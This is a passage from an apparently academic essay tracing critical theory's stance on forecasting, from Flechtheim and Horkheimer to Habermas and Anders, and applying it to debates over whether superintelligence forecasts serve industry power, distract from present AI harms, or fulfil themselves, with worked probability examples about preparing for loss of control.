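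His forecasts were uneven. In 1967 he firmly denied that the Soviet bloc could move towards capitalism. In the 1970 book he named 1990 as a possible date for a vote on German reunification. Germany did reunify that year, but without a referendum and by a route he had not foreseen. He conceded that nobody can check claims about the future in the way other sciences require.

Despite this weakness, Flechtheim's futurology had much in common with critical theory. *The Future of the World* (Andersson, 2018) traces it partly to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who distinguished ideology from utopia, the thinking that helps people change the social order. Flechtheim saw forecasting as a way of criticising ideology. He wanted to work out where a society was heading so that its citizens could judge whether its goals made sense. He doubted that unlimited growth in the West or the five-year plans of the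 East made sense, given their consequences for people and the environment.

### Forecasting for planners

By the time Flechtheim's book appeared, the study of the future had richer backers. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force, employed mathematicians and engineers to think about future wars and weapons. Andersson reports that these scientists looked for a "general theory of the future" and treated the future as a logistics problem in which they had to find the best of many possible developments. Their phrase "the long term" came from work on missiles and space.

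RAND invented the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. This keeps a loud or famous expert from dominating the group, but it also turns the opinions of a few invited people into a number that looks like a measurement. In 1964 a RAND panel estimated when a machine would be able to score above 150 on an intelligence test. This early forecast of very intelligent machines came from the kind of institution that critical theorists deeply distrusted.

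Herman Kahn, a physicist, became famous at RAND for calculating how the United States might survive a nuclear war. He then founded the Hudson Institute and in 1967 published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. They extended long-running trends, such as growing wealth, spreading industry and an increasing capacity for mass destruction, into a "surprise-free" projection, then described alternative futures that departed from it. They treated the projection as a baseline and knew that a future without surprises would itself be very surprising.

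Flechtheim objected to the assumptions behind the baseline. As Keßler explains, he thought Kahn's institute treated planning for the future as a purely technical and mathematical project while leaving the political order as it was. If a forecaster counts a change of political system as a surprise, then the people now in charge stay in charge in the surprise-free future, whether or not the forecaster intends this. A minister who reads only the baseline will therefore prepare for a future in which he is still in power.

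Kahn and Wiener also contributed an essay on the next thirty-three years to Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the record of a commission led by the sociologist Daniel Bell. Bell argued that the West needed forecasting to keep its future open. He thought Soviet planners closed the future by fixing society's goals in advance, whereas social scientists in a liberal society could show citizens where their choices would lead. At the end of *The End of Ideology* he wrote that people still needed utopias, but that these should now state where one wants to go, how to get there, what it would cost and who would pay.

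Bell was asking for what Adorno refused to provide. His demand is reasonable, since someone always bears the burden of change, but the problem was who would decide where that burden fell. On Andersson's reading, Bell gave the job of guiding the public's expectations to a new elite of intellectuals, engineers, planners and systems analysts. A critical theorist would ask why the public could not guide its own expectations.

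### What Habermas did with Kahn's list

In his 1968 essay on technology and science as ideology, Habermas discussed Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations they thought likely by 2000. He picked out those that would allow someone to control other people's behaviour, including new methods of surveillance, more reliable propaganda, electronic stimulation of the brain, and drugs to alter mood and personality.

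Habermas called predictions like those on the planner's list highly controversial, but he used them as a warning. He thought they pointed to a society that could steer its members' behaviour directly and so would no longer need them to accept any rules. He called this a negative utopia, which followed the assumptions of technocratic thinking to their conclusion and showed a tendency already at work. He did not say it would happen, or even that it was possible.

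Habermas borrowed selectively from Kahn and Wiener. They also expected computers to match or surpass some of the most distinctively human intellectual abilities by 2000. Habermas was concerned with techniques that some people might use on others, and he did not take up this forecast.

His objection to technocracy was therefore compatible with looking ahead. In a lecture from the same year, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, Habermas (1968) distinguished the practical questions that technocracy pushes aside from technical questions about the best means to a given goal. A forecast can address the technical question of when a drug that keeps workers alert will become available, but it cannot answer the practical question of whether employers may require workers to take it. Habermas thought Western governments had reduced politics to preventing breakdowns, so they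 no longer needed public discussion of practical questions and had good reason to discourage it.

In the lecture, Habermas also called technocratic thinking "less ideological" than earlier ideologies because it no longer projected any picture of the good life. Earlier rulers had claimed that their subjects lived under a just order, and critics could hold them to that claim. If Habermas was right, the planners had stopped describing a good society for reasons of their own, and a critic who obeyed the ban on images would have no picture of one to offer instead. Habermas looked for a solution in the conditions of fair discussion, which cover how people should decide about their future but leave the decision to them.

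Some of his younger readers were less patient. In August 1968 *Kursbuch*, a left-wing West German magazine edited by the poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger, devoted an issue to the criticism of the future. It opened with Claus Koch's attack on futurology, but it also printed a conversation in which the student leader Rudi Dutschke and two friends described how West Berlin might work if citizens' councils governed it. They evidently thought they could reject the planners' future and still describe their own.

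Andersson sees the field as split between people who wanted to manage the future and people who wanted to free it from management. Flechtheim and his friend Robert Jungk, a journalist, belonged to the second group. The urban theorist Lewis Mumford belonged to it too, though more grudgingly. He noted on another man's draft article that for futurists the future is "a field for more extensive power and greater wealth". Both camps made forecasts, but for different purposes.

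Governments could also use suspicion of forecasts for their own ends, so a critic who asks whom a forecast serves also has to ask whom its rejection serves. Keßler cites a 1972 East German book that called futurology the useless instrument of an outdated society. Four years earlier, East German scholars had demanded a science of social forecasting for their own state. The ruling party objected to other people's forecasts, particularly those in which its rule might end.

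### Horkheimer on prediction

The Frankfurt School had not always distrusted prediction. In a 1933 essay on prediction in the social sciences, published in the Institute's journal, Horkheimer called the ability to predict the touchstone of any science of the real world. He disputed the view that scientists need only establish what would happen under certain conditions, not what will happen. People want laws about what would happen, he replied, so that they can judge actual situations. For example, an engineer who knows the water level at which a dam will burst still has to check how high the river is.

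Horkheimer blamed social scientists' poor predictions partly on their methods and partly on society itself. Under capitalism, he argued, events result from many people's conflicting plans, and everyone experiences the outcome as something beyond their control. If people managed their affairs together and rationally, they could foresee more, because they would have decided on much of what happened.

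It follows, counterintuitively, that prediction should become easier as people become freer. Horkheimer argued that freedom is not the same as caprice. We can usually predict that a reliable friend will keep an appointment, and this doesn't make her less free. He concluded that a sociologist who seriously wants to predict has to work for a more rational society.

This argument is attractive but overstated. People who decide something together can still be wrong about its effects, and a well-organised society would find it no easier to predict earthquakes or the behaviour of a machine that nobody understands. The argument works better for the pace of AI development, which depends heavily on competition between companies. If governments set that pace by agreement, forecasters would have less to guess.

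People at the Institute also made predictions. In November 1937, before he joined, Flechtheim wrote that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union might reach an understanding, and in August 1939 they signed a pact. At the end of 1939, by then in New York, he reasoned that Hitler would not be the one to break it, because Hitler wanted to avoid a war on two fronts. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Neumann's prediction was more accurate, since he had never expected the pact to last.

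Horkheimer's essay shows that a critical theorist can take prediction seriously without giving up the rest of the theory. He demanded that forecasters include the organisation of society among the causes of what they forecast and among the things that people might change. By the end of the war he had lost the confidence he expressed there, and the essay is not evidence of what Adorno thought thirty years later.

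### Whether warnings are exempt

The ban on images applies to pictures of the liberated future, so taken literally it does not cover warnings. The main argument for it does not apply to warnings either. Adorno would not describe the good society because he thought people formed by a bad one cannot know what free people would want, but nobody needs to know that to see that extinction would be bad. His own method, which starts from what is wrong, seems to require some idea of what could go wrong next.

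Jewish tradition makes the same exception. The Hebrew Bible forbids soothsaying, but many of its prophets announce disasters. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They mend their ways, and it doesn't fall. Jonah is annoyed that his forecast was wrong, but it worked as a warning.

Benjamin gave warnings of this kind. In *One-Way Street* (1928), he wrote that bourgeois rule had to end before economic and technical development reached an almost calculable point, which inflation and gas warfare already signalled, or all would be lost. He compared this to cutting a burning fuse before the spark reaches the dynamite. Marx had called revolutions the locomotive of history, but in his notes of 1940 Benjamin suggested that they might be more like passengers reaching for the emergency brake. Stopping history in this way requires some idea of where it is heading.

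In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), Adorno also wrote of catastrophes still to come. On the same page he denied that any universal history leads from savagery to humanity, but thought that one does lead "from the slingshot to the megaton bomb". He was arguing that people's growing control over nature and over one another gives history what unity it has, and that a critic has to trace this unity while denying that it was inevitable. The remark is therefore not technological determinism, though it may sound like it. Adorno held that Hitler had imposed a new duty on everyone, to think and act so that Auschwitz would not be repeated. Carrying out this duty requires asking what might lead to a repetition.

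The philosopher Günther Anders went further and argued that people have an obligation to picture catastrophe. He was Benjamin's cousin and Hannah Arendt's first husband, and he corresponded with Flechtheim, but he never belonged to the Institute. Anders thought the real danger was the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. He called his contemporaries inverted utopians because they were producing a world they could not imagine, the reverse of the ordinary utopian's problem. A pilot, for example, can kill two hundred thousand people by pressing a button, but he cannot picture that many deaths or mourn them.

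Anders therefore wanted people to exercise their imaginations and find the courage to be afraid. He retold the story of Noah, whose neighbours ignored his warnings until he put on mourning clothes and told them he was grieving for tomorrow's dead, including them. That evening a carpenter came to help him build the ark. Anders wrote that, unlike the old prophets of the apocalypse, people like him predicted the end in the hope of being wrong.

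Still, one reason for the ban applies to warnings too, because a person who claims to know the coming disaster can demand obedience as easily as one who claims to know the way to paradise. Anders also gave no method for deciding which disasters are worth the effort of imagining. He hardly needed one for nuclear war, since the bomb existed and had already destroyed two cities. But a vivid imagination is a poor guide to a disaster that depends on a future machine, and somebody has to estimate whether the machine is possible and what it would do.

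Adorno and Anders warned of a weapon that governments already had, so a critic could conclude that they set no precedent for discussing superintelligence. Habermas is a clearer precedent. In 1968 he thought the possibility of governing a society by drugs and electrodes was worth discussing, although nobody could do it then and he doubted that anyone ever would. He took the possibility from a forecast by Herman Kahn.

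## Superintelligence forecasts read as ideology

Habermas took Kahn's forecast as a warning about the society that had produced it. Today's critics of AI are more likely to ask who profits from such forecasts. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made their case most fully in December 2025, calling predictions of superintelligence "politics masked as predictions". He argues that executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn of a machine that could destroy humanity while racing to build it, and that the warning makes them look like reluctant but indispensable guardians. In his view, this role suits them because it requires huge investment, little regulation and very few people making the decisions.

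The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, had made a similar case about AGI earlier in the year. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not set up to solve climate change together. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so we should build more data centres. Anyone who believes that AGI will repair the climate can excuse almost any damage done in building it.

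The critics make four claims, and a person could accept any one of them without the others:

- Origin: the forecasts come from people who profit from them.
- Function: the forecasts help companies and officials to gain or keep power.
- Distraction: the forecasts draw attention and money away from harms that AI already does.
- Self-fulfilment: the forecasts attract the resources that bring about what they predict.

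Critics can make all of these claims without saying that the forecasts are false. But Celikates and Flynn define an ideological belief as one that is false or distorted as well as useful to those in power, so on their definition a critic who calls the forecasts ideology also needs an argument about the machines. The AI Now Institute, for example, cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This is the right kind of evidence, but it goes out of date quickly, given how fast the leading models improved in 2026.

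In his theory of communication, Habermas held that anyone who speaks in earnest claims that her statement is true, that she means it, and that it is right by norms her listeners could accept. Listeners can challenge each claim separately. An executive who predicts superintelligence only to raise money is insincere, but his prediction may still come true.

### Who makes the forecasts

To support the claim about the forecasts' origin, a critic would have to show that people with money at stake predict superintelligence more often, or sooner, than equally well-informed people with none. The financial stakes are large. O'Sullivan mentions Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, and the AI Now Institute cites a report that an agreement between the two companies defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Grba adds that the technology industry has financially backed the academic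 field of existential risk studies.

O'Sullivan's own history of the idea complicates this claim. He traces the idea to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that a colleague recalled in 1958, to Good's work in the 1960s, and to a small subculture of futurists in the 1980s and 1990s. No company was then selling anything that resembled AGI. AI companies later took up an existing forecast, so their interests explain its spread better than its origin.

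Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will collapse this winter. He would profit from the repair, but the roof may still be rotten. The critic can reply that she should trust him less than she would trust someone with nothing to sell. That is correct, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much less.

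Suppose she would have put the chance that the roof is rotten at 10%. An independent surveyor warns 80% of people whose roofs are rotten and 20% of people whose roofs are sound. If he warns her, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

The roofer warns 80% of all homeowners, whatever the state of their roofs. After his warning the chance is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 10%.

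His warning gives her no information, so her estimate should stay at 10%. She would have reason to lower it only if he warned people with sound roofs more often than people with rotten ones. A witness's self-interest is a reason to discount his claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Someone still has to inspect the roof.

The discount can apply to sincere people too. If investors prefer founders who promise AGI, founders who doubt it will raise less money and rarely end up running large AI companies. The heads of those companies would mostly believe in AGI even if it were far off, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is near. This is probably the best version of the claim about origin, and it fits the theory of ideology well because it does not require anyone to lie.

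Ideology critique works better against the forecast that superintelligence is coming than against the forecast that it would escape control. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out about the tobacco and energy industries. A manufacturer that says its product might kill everyone would therefore normally seem more believable. Critics answer that in this case, warning of the danger advertises how powerful the product is. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

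*Big bang, low bar* (2024) is a reply to this editorial by the philosopher Huw Price, who observed that the people who raised the alarm included leading academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. They also mention Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who left Google that year mainly so he could criticise it freely.

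These people do have some interests of their own. O'Sullivan argues that universities that want industry money have set up centres for AI safety, and that young researchers follow the funding. But a professor's interest in grants and reputation is much weaker than a founder's interest in a company, and it affects most academic research, including critical research on AI. Some people on the other side have interests too. Nick Clegg was in charge of global affairs at Meta when he expressed scepticism about speculative predictions of what AI will do.

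When warnings come from outside the AI companies, critics have to rely less on motives. They can still argue that independent people help the industry without meaning to, as the AI Now Institute does when it claims that those who most loudly fear existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. But this claim concerns the warnings' effects, and a warning that helps the industry can still be true.

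Price thinks that decision-makers should ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the messenger's credibility. He recalls the engineers who warned in January 1986 that cold weather might make the seals fail on the space shuttle *Challenger*. The officials who dismissed the warning were the ones with an interest, because they wanted to launch. Price also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If he is right, critics can't dismiss the risk of extinction just by showing that some of the people who warn of it are unreliable.

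### Whom the forecasts serve

A belief can serve the powerful no matter who first held it. To show that superintelligence forecasts do this, a critic has to show that companies benefit from them. The AI Now Institute names two benefits: investors keep paying for more computing power, and governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already use.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, add that extinction is a convenient worry for a company. The company keeps making profits as long as AI remains controllable, and profits no longer matter if everyone is dead. It can therefore look responsible by funding research on a distant danger, whereas a law protecting the people who label its data would cost it money immediately.

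This argument overlooks what many of those who give the warnings want governments to do. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe a California bill that the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, helped to draft. It would have required companies to test their models for safety and made them legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, citing among other things the burden on the state's AI companies. The bill evidently did not suit these companies, although vague talk of extinction may well do so.

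O'Sullivan's answer to cases like this is that talk of superintelligence serves power, and that people with power drop it as soon as it threatens their money. His example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and he was soon back in charge. The episode is good evidence that Microsoft had more power than the board. But if the forecasts count as serving power both when companies use them and when companies override them, no event could count against the claim. A critic could avoid this by saying in advance which uses of the forecasts help companies.

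The forecasts might also weaken democracy by creating a sense of urgency. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, analysed 31 prominent texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts wrote 13, people who fear catastrophe wrote ten, critics of both wrote five, and three presented several views. The enthusiasts wanted to speed AI up and the catastrophists wanted to rein it in, but both assumed that it was accelerating and that people had to act quickly. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that urgency favours those who can act quickly, such as companies and compliant officials, over citizens who need time to deliberate. They also object to the claim, common in both camps, that AI affects "humanity" as a whole, because it hides that some groups will lose much more than others and makes it harder for those groups to organise.

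This is plausible, since governments often take powers in an emergency that they would not otherwise get. But the evidence is a set of texts that the researchers picked for their prominence, and texts cannot show that anyone took a particular decision away from the public. The critics in the sample also called for immediate action, in their case against exploitation by AI companies. And some emergencies are real, which can justify acting without public consultation, as when someone calls the fire brigade. Anyone who objects to urgent action in such a case has to argue that there is no emergency.

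Even the meaning of AGI may reflect what companies want. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition treats paid work as the measure of intelligence, so caring for one's own children does not count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such choices are unavoidable and want people to make them openly. A value-laden definition affects what a forecast is about, but it does not make the forecast false. If OpenAI's founders are right that a machine will be able to do most paid work better than people, a critic of capitalism has more reason than most people to care.

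Other criticisms do bear on whether the forecasts are true. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries and reviewed the 81 papers left after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, and one paper concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make speculation look objective and give the people who produce it the status of experts. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and international politics.

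An engineer with no interest in ideology could make the same complaint, because leaving out the supply of chips makes a forecast worse. The finding covers only peer-reviewed papers, though, and Bareis and colleagues note that much of the debate takes place in books and on blogs.

### Whether they distract from present harms

O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and time their breaks. He also describes people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of violence and child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. He thinks these workers get less help because politicians and journalists focus on imaginary machines.

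Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the making of policy, it lets companies direct public debate towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms that AI does today.
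3. So it does distract them.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives also dominate policy in many industries where nobody talks about extinction. OpenAI's whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted the public to be afraid. Governor Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

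These are only a few episodes, and a critic could pick others. Both sides even cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues mention it because it addressed bias, fraud and job losses, and O'Sullivan because its most forceful obligations fell on the developers of the largest models. Both descriptions could be accurate. Settling the matter would require knowing what the order would have contained if nobody had been worried about extinction.

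(One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the choice of examples, but the argument is no worse for it.)

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks and benefits of AI. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines relative to the control group.

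| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
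| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of those would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

Only one result looks like distraction from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference just missed statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In every other case where the headlines clearly changed opinions about present harms, they made people more worried. Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so,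 regardless of what they had read.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act, reach a compatible conclusion. They report that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Talk of extinction therefore seems to be a poor way to distract the public.

Hoes cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. Her participants gave their ratings after seeing only five headlines, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage might do. The main limitation is that they measured worry. People can worry about two things at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism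 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

The evidence about money is thinner. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to research on AI safety. This takes money from the victims of biased software only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on them. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, so the foundation might have bought malaria nets instead. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics have kept their funding, but this does not show how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. One could learn more by comparing countries where politicians talked a lot about extinction with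 countries where they did not, looking at these organisations' budgets and the time legislators spent on present harms.

Even if such a study found a great deal of distraction, the distraction might be justified if the forecast is correct. A woman who learns that she has a tumour may stop thinking about her toothache. The tooth still hurts and still needs treatment, but nobody would blame the doctor for changing the subject. Someone who objects to the distraction must think that the diagnosis is wrong or that the doctor has exaggerated it. How much attention superintelligence deserves depends partly on how likely it is, so this criticism relies on a forecast of its own.

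### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

O'Sullivan describes a similar process in AI, much as Dean does in writing about inevitability. Investors hear that AGI is near and put money into the companies that promise it. Researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI join those companies, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their national champions. The companies then have the staff and computing power to build more capable models, which investors take as a sign that the forecast was right. In O'Sullivan's words, the prediction succeeds because "it commanded resources".

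Garibay-Petersen and colleagues explain this with an idea from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who noticed that some modern political concepts raise expectations beyond what people have yet experienced, and that people who use these concepts are partly trying to bring about the future they expect. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think "artificial intelligence" has become such a concept. "Socialism" is another, so the label is not a criticism in itself.

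Another calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that a company has a 40% chance of building superintelligence by a certain date if investors fund it fully, and a 5% chance if they do not. Before anyone makes the forecast, the chance of full funding is 20%, so the chance of superintelligence is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

The forecast persuades investors and raises the chance of full funding to 90%. The chance of superintelligence is now

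0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%.

People have tripled the chance that the forecast comes true by making it, but they have not changed the 40%, which depends on whether the methods work. Enthusiasm among investors would not have produced a perpetual motion machine, for example.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration started the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for new military capabilities and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. The programme spent a billion dollars and failed even by its own standards. The AI Now Institute presents this as a caution against paying for AGI today. It is also evidence that forecasts of advanced AI do not reliably fulfil themselves.

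O'Sullivan has a related difficulty. He complains that since the mid-twentieth century researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the date keeps slipping. If so, repeating the forecast was clearly not enough to make it come true. He could reasonably answer that nobody had spent money on this scale before, but then the present forecast differs from the failed ones in an important respect, and their failure is weaker evidence against it.

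The forecast of lost control could also fulfil itself, though less obviously, by making companies hurry. Believing that a machine will escape does not help it escape, and people who take the warning seriously may prevent it, as the people of Nineveh averted the destruction Jonah foretold. But O'Sullivan describes companies that each justify going faster by pointing to a less careful rival, and companies in a hurry have less time to find out whether they can control what they are building. If forecasts of superintelligence speed up this race, they make both its creation and the loss of control more likely.

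O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is who benefits from making people believe in AGI, rather than whether it is coming. But he also says that this belief attracts the money and researchers that would be needed to build it. That claim bears directly on whether the forecasts are true, and it counts in their favour. If he is right about it, the question of whether AGI is coming becomes harder to set aside.

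## Whether one can decline to forecast

O'Sullivan sets aside the question of whether AGI is coming because he thinks another question matters more. The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann had a more principled reason for leaving such questions alone. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised colleagues who debated the ethics of nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the molecular scale) by imagining that it might one day abolish ageing or link minds to machines.

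### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann thought that these debates follow a pattern. Someone begins with a technology that might be possible, drops the "if", and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. Ageing was his clearest example. It is fair to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without the "if", anyone who doubts that research will soon stop ageing is already an accomplice to murder. A remote chance has become a duty to support the research, without anyone having to show that the research would work.

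He also argued that ethical concern is limited, so people who devote it to thought-reading machines have less for the mood-altering electrodes that surgeons already implant to treat tremors and depression. He doubted that anyone could judge a transformed humanity, because people's standards come from their own situation. Adorno had a similar reason for refusing to picture a liberated society.

Nordmann's targets included Bostrom's 2006 argument that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should also consider scenarios with it. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding a hearing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. He thought Bostrom was asking people to work out the consequences of something "incredible". Bareis and Ackerl now use Nordmann's argument against talk of existential risk from AI.

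The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that concern about speculation was a distraction. She argued that ethicists who avoided speculative scenarios would leave scientists without guidance and abandon some of the most important projects in ethics. She wanted them to concentrate on whatever would do most for what people value, whether or not the problem had already arrived. She added that cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough.

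Nordmann is right that nobody may drop the "if", although, as Roache noted, he does not attribute the accusation of murder to anyone. But a person who estimates how likely the "if" is has not dropped it. Nordmann's point about scarcity supports Roache more than it supports him, because people need some idea of how likely a future harm is to divide a scarce resource sensibly between it and a present one. Nordmann himself made forecasts when he called human-level AI incredible and when he wrote in a footnote that invasive enhancement looked "doomed from the start" both technically and economically.

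One of the extrapolations Nordmann criticised can now be checked. According to the minutes of a workshop, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through implanted electrodes in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. At that rate of improvement, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no trend led from moving a cursor by concentration to communicating thoughts. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a patient with implanted electrodes had produced 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but much closer than Nordmann's criticism would suggest. He was right that the electrodes do not read thoughts, since they pick up the patient's attempts to move her mouth.

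Nordmann left critics a way to discuss the future without choosing between scenarios. They could question the visions behind research that somebody is already funding. By this test superintelligence is now a legitimate subject, because companies are spending enormous sums to build it. But a critic who asks whether anyone should want superintelligence has not asked whether the research will succeed, or whether people could control the result.

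Other philosophers have sought a middle position. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts far-fetched cases in basic moral theory if someone first shows why moral principles should apply to them, but finds them harder to justify in applied ethics. Armin Grunwald would allow speculation about future technologies if people are clear about what kind of knowledge it is, but would not call it applied ethics. Hannah Maslen, in a piece for the Oxford Martin School, proposes that the more a writer has to guess about a technology, the more theoretical the inquiry should remain. These rules are sensible for philosophers, but they do not help a government that has to decide this year what to do about AI, because doing nothing is also a practical decision.

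### Tacit forecasts

A tacit forecast is an unstated expectation about the future that a person's arguments or choices depend on. Suppose a government can prepare for a loss of control over AI at a cost of 1, and that preparing would avert a loss of 50. If *p* is the chance that it will need the preparation, it can expect to avert a loss of 50*p*. Preparing pays when

50*p* > 1, or *p* > 2%.

A government that declines to estimate *p* and does nothing acts just as it would if it had put the chance below 2%.

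Its ministers may not believe this, and they could have other reasons for doing nothing. The preparation might work only half the time. It would then avert an expected loss of 25*p*, and the threshold would rise to 4%. Or it might hand more power to AI companies, as many critics fear, and this harm would raise its true cost from 1 to 5. The threshold would then be 10%, or 20% if the preparation also worked only half the time. A critic can make both arguments without naming a date for superintelligence. But they only raise the threshold, and someone who uses them to justify doing nothing must still think the chance is below it.

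The government could also wait for better evidence. Suppose *p* is 10%, and the government can still prepare at the same cost if it gets a warning in time. If it prepares now, it pays 1. If it waits, it pays nothing when there is no danger, 1 when there is a danger and the warning comes in time, and 50 when the warning comes too late. With a 10% chance that the warning is too late, waiting costs on average

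0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50) = 0.59,

so waiting is better. With a 50% chance, it costs

0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 50) = 2.55,

and the government should prepare now. "Wait and see" therefore depends on a forecast of how much warning people would get.

This applies to people who advise others on how to divide their attention, as the staff of AlgorithmWatch do when they object that superintelligence gets too much of it. It does not apply to everyone who is silent about superintelligence. A scholar who writes about Adorno's analysis of radio speeches and never mentions AI, for example, has made no forecast.

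The philosopher Seth Lazar tries to meet Nordmann's objections in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He would look for features of plausible successors to today's systems that would make particular harms more likely, given society as it is, rather than predict how AI will turn out overall. For example, he expects power to become more concentrated if large platform companies supply the agents that act for their users. He limits this method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now.

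One can study what would follow if very powerful AI were built without predicting that it will be. Such study can show which precautions would be useful, but not how much to spend on them. When Lazar argues that very powerful AI deserves this kind of study now, he relies on a forecast that there is a "non-trivial prospect" of it within a decade.

### Enormous losses and tiny chances

One objection to the 2% rule is that anyone who imagines a large enough loss can use it to demand any precaution. If the loss is 50 billion instead of 50, the threshold falls to one in 50 billion, and nobody can show that the chance of a machine takeover is smaller than that. Philosophers discuss an extreme case called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to do astronomical harm by magic if you refuse.

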